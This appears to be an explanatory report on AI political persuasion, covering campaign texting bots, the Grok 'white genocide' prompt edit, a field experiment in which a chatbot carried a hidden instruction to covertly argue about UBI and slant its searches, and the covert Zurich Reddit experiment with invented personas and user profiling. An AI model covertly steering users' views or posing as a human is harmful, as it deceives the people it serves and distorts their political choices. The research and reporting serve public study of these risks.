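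AI phone calls are less common than AI text conversations. Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania Democrat who ran for Congress in an earlier election, used an AI caller named Ashley that could speak more than 20 languages. Her spokesman told iNFOnews that some people had thorough conversations with it, while many gave one-word answers, as they would to a bank's phone system. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that a Republican operative described persuasive phone agents in April 2026 as something still to come. One legal obstacle is that federal regulators restricted AI-generated voices in robocalls after a call imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the 2024 primary.

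### How many people reply

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to the firm's texts and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high ones gives the share of recipients who have a long exchange:

- low: 5% × 10% = 0.5%
- high: 10% × 20% = 2%

Across the 2.5 million texts the firm had sent by July, that would be 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges. Santalucia reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8–1.2% of texts, which is within that range.

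The figures are consistent only if "conversation" means something close to a long exchange. If any reply counted, a 5–10% response rate would have produced 125,000 to 250,000 conversations. This calculation also assumes each text went to a different person, although campaigns often text the same number several times. All the figures come from a company that sells the service, and the response rate could include people who replied only to stop the texts.

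Engagement in Wisconsin may have been lower. Ten thousand out of 1.1 million is 0.9%, about the same as Vector's rate for conversations, but Wisconsin Public Radio describes the 10,000 as people who *responded*, while Deseret News (2026) describes them as *conversations*. If the figure counts everyone who replied, and Vector's 10–20% applies to them, only 1,000 to 2,000 people had a long exchange, or about one to two in every thousand who got a text.

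Subtext claims a peak response rate of 4.77% for IONCandidate, which it says is nearly five times the industry standard, implying a standard of about 1%. The usual rate for IONCandidate is probably lower than its peak. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, imagines a campaign that sends 100,000 messages and has to handle 20,000 replies. He offers this 20% response rate as an illustration, but it is more than twenty times the rate his own company achieved in Wisconsin.

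### The cost of persuading one voter

In their 2025 comparison of chatbots and campaign videos, Chen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. People must first *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. Survey experiments measure only the second step, but a campaign has to pay for the first as well:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)**

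To estimate the cost of persuading one person, the researchers used an effect of 5 percentage points for both the chatbot and the video. Each had raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points at first and by roughly 5 points a month later. The researchers priced the video as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, and assumed that 1% of its effect would survive. The video's cost per person persuaded is therefore $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01), or $100.

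They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot and assumed that all of its effect would survive:

- An ordinary Meta advertisement produced 55 conversations for about $200. With 5 cents each for the model, a conversation cost $3.68 and a persuaded voter $74.
- The Meta advertisement that offered people a dollar to chat brought the cost down to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded voter.
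- Recruiting people through the survey site Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation and $48 per persuaded voter.

The chatbot's advantage disappears under fairly small changes to these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement costs what Google's data suggest ($2.70–8.10 per thousand views) | $5–16 | $48–74 |
| Chatbot keeps half its survey effect | $100 | $96–147 |
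| Both keep 14%, the experts' median guess for advertisements | $7 | $341–526 |

If the advertisement keeps more than about 2.1% of its survey effect, it is cheaper than every version of the chatbot. Chen and colleagues chose 1% because field experiments usually find tiny effects from campaign contact and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

The 5 points assumed for the advertisement come from the teacher's three-minute video. A typical campaign advertisement runs 30 or 60 seconds, so this assumption favours the advertisement.

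The cost also depends on which conversations are counted. The $53 estimate includes all 102 people who wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Only 73 of them wrote a second, and counting just those 73 raises the cost to about $73. In the survey, the median participant wrote four messages.

"Persuaded voter" is also too strong a term for someone who has come to support a tuition policy, since that person may still vote the same way as before.

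Chen and colleagues didn't price text messages, but their method also applies to them. At Vector's rate of about a hundred texts per conversation, a conversation would cost $1.05 at one cent per text, including 5 cents for the model. If the survey effect carried over in full, which is untested, persuading one voter would cost $21, or $61 at three cents per text. On that assumption, texting may be a cheaper way to start conversations than advertising on Meta.

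### What 25,000 conversations could do in a close race

Suppose one campaign accounted for all of Vector's reported total of 2.5 million texts and 25,000 conversations. For a conversation held a month before the vote, Chen and colleagues' 5-point figure already combines the effect per conversation and the share that lasts, which are the last two terms of the influence formula.

**High assumption:** 2,500,000 × 1% × 5% = 1,250 votes

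**Low assumption:** 2,500,000 × 1% × 5% × 14% = 175 votes

The low assumption applies the experts' median discount for advertisements to the chatbot. Using the researchers' 1% figure for advertisements instead would give 12 or 13 votes. Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so the chatbot could overturn a lead of up to about 2,500 votes under the high assumption and about 350 under the low one. Either shift could decide an extremely close election, but few are that close.

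A single House race is too small for this many conversations. A congressional district has about 760,000 residents, including children. Texting all of them once would produce 7,600 conversations if 1% of the texts led to one. Those conversations would change 380 votes on the high assumption and 53 on the low. On the same assumptions, conversations with the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin would have changed 500 or 70 votes, in a race that Taylor won easily.

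Several inputs could move these estimates a long way:

- **Timing.** Conversations in the last few days would have little time to fade. At the initial 13 points, 25,000 of them would yield 3,250 votes.
- **Length.** The median survey conversation had nine messages, four from the participant and five from the chatbot. If only a tenth to a fifth of the 25,000 texting conversations were that long, and the rest had no effect, the high estimate would fall to between 125 and 250.
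- **Who answers.** People who reply may already support the candidate. A conversation could still get them to vote or donate, but it can't win them over.
- **The subject.** The 5 points concern a policy. Opinions of famous candidates moved much less in the experiments, though a judge or a first-time candidate may be closer to a policy that voters have barely thought about.

### What has come out since the election

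No public evidence so far shows how many votes AI texting won. In July, NPR had difficulty establishing even how many campaigns were using it. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still listed the effectiveness of AI in elections as a fundamental open question. They also cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, far more than the roughly 1% who reply to a campaign's bot. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later.

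Election results can't settle the question, because a candidate who texts voters also advertises, canvasses and benefits or suffers from the national mood. A campaign could randomly leave some voters off its texting list and compare the two groups afterwards, but with so few people replying, the difference would be almost invisible. For a yes-or-no outcome that splits voters about evenly, a common rule of thumb for the size of such a test is:

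**people needed in each group ≈ 4 ÷ (difference to detect)²**

If 1% of the people who get a text have a conversation, and each conversation has an effect of 5 percentage points, the difference between the texted group and the control group is 0.05 percentage points. Detecting it would take about 16 million people in each group, more than the population of Wisconsin.

A better design would randomly assign people only after they reply, either to the campaign's bot or to one that gives only neutral information, such as polling hours, so that everyone in the comparison has a conversation. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,600 people per group, which a firm with 10,000 replies could manage if enough people answered a survey afterwards. Detecting the 0.7-point effect in the low assumption above would take more than 80,000 per group. A firm that ran the smaller test and found no effect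 could therefore rule out the high assumption but not the low one.

### How people judge AI outreach

Even a campaign that persuades the people who reply may put off others who learn that it uses AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this reaction with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade people. Participants then rated the idea, almost entirely on seven-point scales.

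| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |
| Threat to their freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaign contact in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
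| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

Of the four differences in willingness to take part, only the British drop for persuasion is statistically clear. The differences on all the other measures are clear. Participants mainly saw persuasion as a threat to their freedom. Their objection to AI was more that it is an improper way to campaign, and the use of AI damaged their view of the organisation at least as much as an open attempt to persuade them did.

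In the United States, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade added together, while in Britain they partly overlapped on four of the six ratings. The researchers had expected the combined penalty to be larger than the sum of the two. The penalty for AI was generally largest when the campaign only wanted to inform people. This is awkward for firms like Convos, whose texts tend to present the bot as a source of answers. The Wisconsin message, in which a "virtual assistant" offers to take questions, is much closer to the informational version than to the persuasive one.

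Using AI had no measurable effect on willingness to take part, but willingness was already low, averaging 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that some voters write more when they know they are texting an AI. His evidence is anecdotal, though one British result is consistent with it. The more British participants tended to avoid political conversations, the more favourably they responded to the chatbot compared with the human when asked about taking part.

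A campaign that tracks only its reply rate would miss any damage to its reputation. At a 1% reply rate, 99 people get the text and don't reply for every person who has a conversation. If the conversation makes that person 5 points more likely to support the candidate, an average loss of only 0.05 points among the other 99 cancels the gain. Nobody has measured whether such a loss occurs. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about trust, not votes, and their participants only imagined being contacted, always by a campaign that opposed them on an issue they cared about. Many real recipients will also delete the text without noticing that an AI is involved.

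Campaigns could avoid the AI penalty by hiding their use of AI, at least until someone found out, although a few states already require them to disclose it. Hiding it may do little to make the conversations more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, half of the chatbots introduced themselves as human and half as AI, and the two groups were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later.

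### The dispute over campaign bots

Campaigns and their suppliers say that campaigns can now answer everyone who writes to them. Carroll points out that anyone who gets a text can reply with any question at any time before the election. This is useful to a candidate with few volunteers, and Wilson says the technology "helps campaigns do more with less". Deseret News mentions that Zohran Mamdani used chatbots to organise volunteers when he ran for mayor of New York against the party establishment. Small campaigns can afford the model, but the side with more money still has an advantage because campaigns must buy lists of phone numbers and send a hundred texts for each conversation.

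The suppliers' other main argument is that the bots help politicians listen. Convos tells its clients which questions and frustrations come up most often. These reports can be useful, especially for finding problems that pollsters didn't think to ask about. But they cover only the small share of recipients who replied, and in Wisconsin the list contained only voters the group considered undecided. A campaign that treats ten thousand of these conversations as a survey of the public could easily be misled, and would do better with a random sample of a thousand people.

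Critics worry most about what the bots might say. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. A false promise about a tax or a hospital is harder to correct in a private text than in a speech, because no reporter or opponent sees it. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication technology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that misinformation was always possible but used to be very difficult to spread at scale and almost in real time.

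Records of these conversations help campaigns learn what voters think, but they also raise privacy concerns. A voter who explains why she fears losing her health insurance may think she is just asking a question, but the campaign then has a record of her finances and health that it can use in its next appeal. Axios found that many Democratic operatives were wary of AI, partly for privacy reasons.

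Some of the strongest objections come from people who sell campaign texting. Justice of Peerly considers it unethical to have generative AI talk to voters, and he told NPR that a disclaimer makes the practice "a lot better" but defeats the original purpose of texting them. His company sells texting by humans, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Still, a text from a volunteer shows a voter that someone cares enough about the candidate to spend an evening texting strangers, which a text from a bot can't show. If bots also make it cheap to answer every reply, campaigns have more reason to send texts, and voters who already ignore five a day may get more of them.

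## A chatbot that quietly argues with its own users

The provider of a popular chatbot, unlike a campaign, has no trouble starting conversations. The fear is that by adding one sentence to its system prompt, it could start nudging millions of people towards a party or policy overnight, and none of them could see what had changed.

### Grok and South Africa

A crude version of this happened on 14 May 2025. Users of Elon Musk's social network X can ask questions of Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the theory that white people there are the target of an extermination campaign. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them but added a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

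According to SpaceDaily, one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with "white genocide", and it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence because it can be invented, but xAI partly confirmed this one. It said someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Whoever made the change, it matched the views of xAI's owner, Musk, who had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide against white people.

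xAI promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock and new checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where, IT-Online reports, the public can comment on every change. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok then questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and that xAI didn't make clear whether the same edit was responsible. The company had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

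Published prompts should help outsiders catch another edit like this one, if the published version is the one in use. They don't reveal changes made in post-training. Grok was easy to catch because its answers were absurd, but a chatbot that mentioned a policy only when a user was already discussing wages would look normal.

### An experiment with a hidden instruction

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built a chatbot of this subtler kind for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, enrolled.

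The researchers ran their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It used DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an alternative. People who already used another chatbot could import a file of their preferences. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would be familiar with the chatbot before it began to argue. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

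The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a bot that argued openly against their view.

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and his co-authors chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have some interest in UBI as a response to job losses, so they might want to promote it.

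The hidden instruction appeared under the heading "Private confidential goals". It told the model to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, explain what UBI is, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The model could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave the subject alone if no opening arose. A second model checked each insertion, and if the closing paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the software deleted it before the participant saw it. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

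A company that did this to its customers would be manipulating them under the hidden-aim test, even if everything the chatbot said about UBI were true. Someone who asks for help with a household budget has no reason to think the chatbot is trying to change her political views.

At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI. The effects are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers typically vary.

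| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for or against $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Words in sentences naming UBI, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
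| Users' sense that it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

One conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hints. The effect of the hints is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% range of zero to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for an effect in one direction only. The change of 1 percentage point could be anything from 3.7 points in the intended direction to 1.6 points in the opposite direction.

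The experiment is also an early test of whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no detectable difference between the groups at any point and no clear upward trend.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot seldom argued with users because UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money to the home page for all three groups. The share of people who had encountered the topic nearly doubled in the last three weeks. At the earlier pace, reaching the same share would have taken 11 more weeks.

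Some of these mentions weren't arguments. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose UBI, it often acknowledged the benefits and then expressed some doubt. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued the assigned side.

If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who did get an argument would have moved about as far as those in the open conversation. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who got at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Assuming it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached is:

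**effect on people reached = effect on the whole group ÷ extra share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD**

The researchers' own figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD from an open conversation. So rarity explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, but not the remaining factor of about five.

Most of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. In survey experiments, AI persuades best in long conversations full of claims, and a sentence or two at the end of an answer about rent is a much weaker treatment. Length may not explain all of it, though. People who got any arguments got an average of 2.7, so they may have read roughly 150 words about UBI over the eight weeks, not far below the 212 in one open conversation. But those words came in pieces, sometimes weeks apart, in answers to questions about something else.

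People had also had time to forget the arguments, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This comparison isn't random, because it depends on what people chose to talk about. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings got an average of 1.87 arguments, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

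Two other tests make it unlikely that a poor model or a badly written prompt explains the small UBI effect in the main experiment. In a conventional survey experiment on UBI, DeepSeek moved people 0.56 SD and Claude moved them 0.82 SD. The other test took place on the platform itself, before the main experiment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had either a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health or a balanced instruction. The one-sided version moved people 0.17 SD further towards its position than the balanced one did, five times the UBI effect in the main experiment. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had practically disappeared after nine.

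This side experiment is the more worrying of the two. The model had a hidden instruction not to mention harms unprompted and to word its web searches to find studies favourable to social media. Afterwards, participants were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and the difference was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. A user who clicked on the sources could have found real research and still been misled about what scientists think. The test wasn't preregistered, and participants were paid to raise the subject, but it suggests that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well once the user is already discussing the relevant topic.

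### What users noticed

The participants noticed the hidden persuasion a little. They were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD on each question. Their trust in it didn't fall measurably, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else, although the weekly payments gave them a reason to keep going.

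Hiding the persuasion seems to have had little benefit. The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the hidden one and about twelve times as noticeable, so the two raised roughly the same amount of suspicion relative to how much they persuaded. The comparison is loose, because people rated the open bot right after one chat and the hidden one after weeks of ordinary use.

To get a larger effect, a provider would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would probably annoy its customers. The researchers took 437 messages to which the chatbot had replied with a hint about UBI and generated new replies under the open instruction to persuade. A reward model that predicts which replies users prefer scored the replies with hints 0.41 SD higher than the new ones. Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to make a chatbot persuade people effectively and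 undetected by changing its instructions alone.

### How far the result carries

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Americans are relatively open to argument about UBI, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas. During the experiment, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday money and work questions in another 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A chatbot would therefore rarely have a natural chance to discuss abortion. The payments and the news digest also created openings that might not arise with a company's ordinary users.

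Other features of the study probably made its estimate of the effect too low. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers changed only the prompt, without the post-training for persuasion that made some models considerably more persuasive in the survey experiments. They also let the chatbot search for sources on UBI normally, whereas a company could have favoured sources on one side, as the social media instruction did. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the chatbot for four weeks rather than years. People who trusted it before the arguments began moved 0.060 SD and the rest 0.021 SD, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

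A provider could also favour the left or the right across hundreds of topics instead of pushing one policy, which would solve the shortage of opportunities to influence users. Velez and colleagues reply that this would change many more answers and so give outside auditors more chances to detect it. That is plausible, but it depends on auditors checking and being able to tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one.

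The experiment did not measure how long the effects lasted, which matters for elections. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect in the first survey was so small.

### How often people raise politics themselves

A provider doesn't need to find an opening if the user asks about an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September:

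| Subject of US Claude conversations | Share |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |

On the researchers' platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks were about the midterms. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's public data from April and May and found that politics, on a narrower definition, made up about half a percent of US conversations. Politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. That is about 0.015% of all conversations, close to Anthropic's figure for September.

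These are percentages of conversations, and the share of people who raise elections is larger. If the average user has ten conversations a week and nobody raises the election twice, 0.51% of conversations means about 5% of users raised it that week. This is roughly consistent with Pew's figure of 8% of US adults for the whole election.

People also talk to chatbots about politics more when they are about to vote. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. The general election had a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share.

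Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that in judicial races and on ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. These requests give a provider an especially good opportunity to influence a vote, because the voter has asked for help, knows little about the contest, and may fill in the ballot within hours, before the effect can fade.

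Velez and colleagues are less concerned, because people who discuss politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged and the hardest to persuade. That is probably right for a Senate race, but it is much less convincing for a county judge, whom even a keen follower of national politics may never have heard of. A reader commented under the Free Systems article that people usually look things up when they are unsure, so information they request may change their views more than unsolicited information. Nobody has yet tested this with a hidden instruction in a real election.

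### Chatbots as voting advisers

During the 2026 campaign, some voters photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such tools should ideally draw on a verified database of candidates and platforms instead of the whole internet. But he was reluctant to dismiss them, because most people won't spend hours researching a local race. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search, but chatbots had since become more accurate. He thought they probably favoured the more vocal candidates, presumably because they can find more about those candidates.

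Chatbots can give lopsided advice even if nobody intends it. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports on an analysis which found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when users asked whom to vote for, and that they were unsuitable for election advice. Tiffany Hsu's New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III to study the answers voters get. The researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, but Berinsky warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

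An accidental lean isn't manipulation in the sense of having a hidden aim, but it could move as many votes as a deliberate one. It also helps a dishonest provider hide a deliberate lean. If answers already vary from user to user and lean somewhat to one side, a voter who gets a slanted reply can't tell whether anyone chose the slant.

Companies have done the most about factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now shows registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials. ChatGPT still relies on the model and its web searches for harder questions, such as which candidate is better on schools or what a ballot measure would really do.

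### Whether limited reach protects the public

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues against alarm in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI persuades people in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is difficult and changing views they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit harmful and helpful uses alike, so a health service trying to talk people out of smoking would face the same ones as a propagandist.

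Simon wrote in September, before the UBI results came out. The results mostly support his argument but also change it a little. A provider already has its users' attention, but that attention is on whatever they asked about. If a user asks about a spreadsheet, the chatbot has to answer that question, and every detour into politics makes it a worse product.

Karthik Tadepalli goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all had superhuman persuasion, we should see it working by now, and there is no evidence that it is. This argument is weaker than it looks, because detecting the effect of campaign texting could take a trial with 16 million people per group. A provider's hidden instruction would be even harder to detect from outside, since there would be no list of who had received it. Linch, writing for the research organisation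 Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion with more doubt in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

The opposing view starts from the number of users. Suppose three million people vote in a state, half of them use one company's chatbot, and half of those users oppose the measure the company favours. The hidden instruction then has 750,000 people to work on. If it shifts 1% of them, as in the UBI experiment:

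750,000 × 1% = 7,500 votes

The margin moves by twice that, 15,000 votes, or half a percentage point. By comparison, 2.5 million campaign texts would change about 1,250 votes even if the conversations worked as well as they do in surveys. Because the 1% figure is uncertain, the true number could be anywhere from zero to almost 28,000 votes. It would presumably be smaller in a contest between two famous candidates.

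The experiment is good evidence that a company couldn't quietly reverse public opinion on a policy by editing a prompt. But it can't rule out a shift large enough to decide a close vote, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. The risk seems greatest for an obscure ballot measure in the last few days of a campaign, when people are asking the chatbot how to vote.

### Who controls the models

Restructured News' *Believe Me* draws a different lesson from the research on AI persuasion, arguing that we should worry less about chatbots winning debates with us than about whether the systems we use for information will be honest or serve somebody else's agenda. It argues that whoever designs and supplies the models gains influence over opinion, and that persuasive skill matters less. The social media test supports this, because the chatbot changed people's idea of the scientific consensus just by choosing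 what to look up and what to leave out.

Newspapers and broadcasters have always had this kind of power. But everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so a rival or a critic can point out the slant. A chatbot gives each user a different answer in private. The supplier's choices also carry over into the bots that campaigns and shops build on its models.

Several groups besides the provider's management may want to use this power. Governments can apply pressure as customers. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that put "ideological agendas" ahead of truthfulness and accuracy, and that the order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic said it had been training Claude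 to be even-handed since early 2024. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that wants government contracts may well find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

Even-handedness also requires someone to decide which positions deserve equal space and which are wrong. A company that decides this in good faith still decides it for all its users at once. Politicians have started trying to influence what chatbots say about them. One way is to publish material that the chatbots' web searches will find, which requires no access to the prompt or the model.

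Individual employees may have this power too. By xAI's account, the Grok edit got past the company's review and went live on X in the middle of the night. xAI failed to control its own prompt twice in four months, so the risk isn't limited to companies that set out to steer their users.

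## The covert Reddit experiment and the warning about AI swarms

An operator without an app or a list of phone numbers can go where people are already arguing and pretend to be one of them. Researchers from the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users. People post an opinion there and ask others to argue against it. If a reply makes the original poster reconsider, they award it a "delta" (∆). The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers didn't ask its moderators for permission.

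### How the bots worked

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 34 accounts, but the archive they analysed has 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The moderators released this archive with Reddit's permission. It may be incomplete, because 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 comments.

*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the statement that revealed the experiment, lists some of the personas: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. According to 404 Media, another bot claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen "firsthand" how talk of men against women hurts vulnerable people. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive. The model labelled 43% of the comments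 as claiming some identity in the first person, 65% as appealing to personal experience and only 4% as claiming formal credentials. Inventing personal experience is convenient because a stranger can't check it and may feel rude for asking.

The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system produced a comment:

1. A model skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
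2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received a profile of the author. The third was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.
3. For the personalised version, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
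4. The AI wrote 16 drafts, and a model acting as judge picked one in a knockout tournament.
5. The software posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reprints the instructions to the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A researcher reviewed every comment. The review plan, which the political scientist Kevin Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, was to delete comments that were ethically problematic or that mentioned an AI had written them.

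### What the deltas can show

The draft measures success by the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Comparisons among the three AI versions are the most reliable because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Giving the AI a profile of the post's author made no detectable difference, which fits the tiny gains from personal data in the survey experiments. The version trained on the forum's winning comments did about half as well as the others, though the others also used a wider mix of models.

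The comparison with humans is much weaker. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to humans or AI, and the AI system wrote 16 drafts of each comment, which few people would do. The draft paper ranks the personalised AI in the 99th percentile of users and says this approaches thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. Munger calls the ranking meaningless because the study didn't control for effort or truth. The system could invent the ideal life story for each post, which gave it an advantage over people who stick to their own.

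Munger's other objection concerns deleted posts. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that later disappeared, which left 478. If authors were more likely to leave a post up when a reply had impressed them, the remaining posts would exaggerate the AI's success. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect. The draft's figures allow a worst-case estimate. Suppose the three groups were the same size and none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta:

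deltas earned ≈ 478 × (18.0% + 16.8% + 9.0%) ÷ 3 ≈ 70

70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

This is still more than twice the human rate of 2.7%. Deletions could explain about two thirds of the AI's lead over humans, but probably not all of it.

A delta is also an unusual measure of persuasion. The people who award them have volunteered to have their views challenged, on a forum where conceding a good point is normal. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the researchers for not controlling for this reward system, or for bots and trolls among the other users. A delta may mark only a small concession, and nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed.

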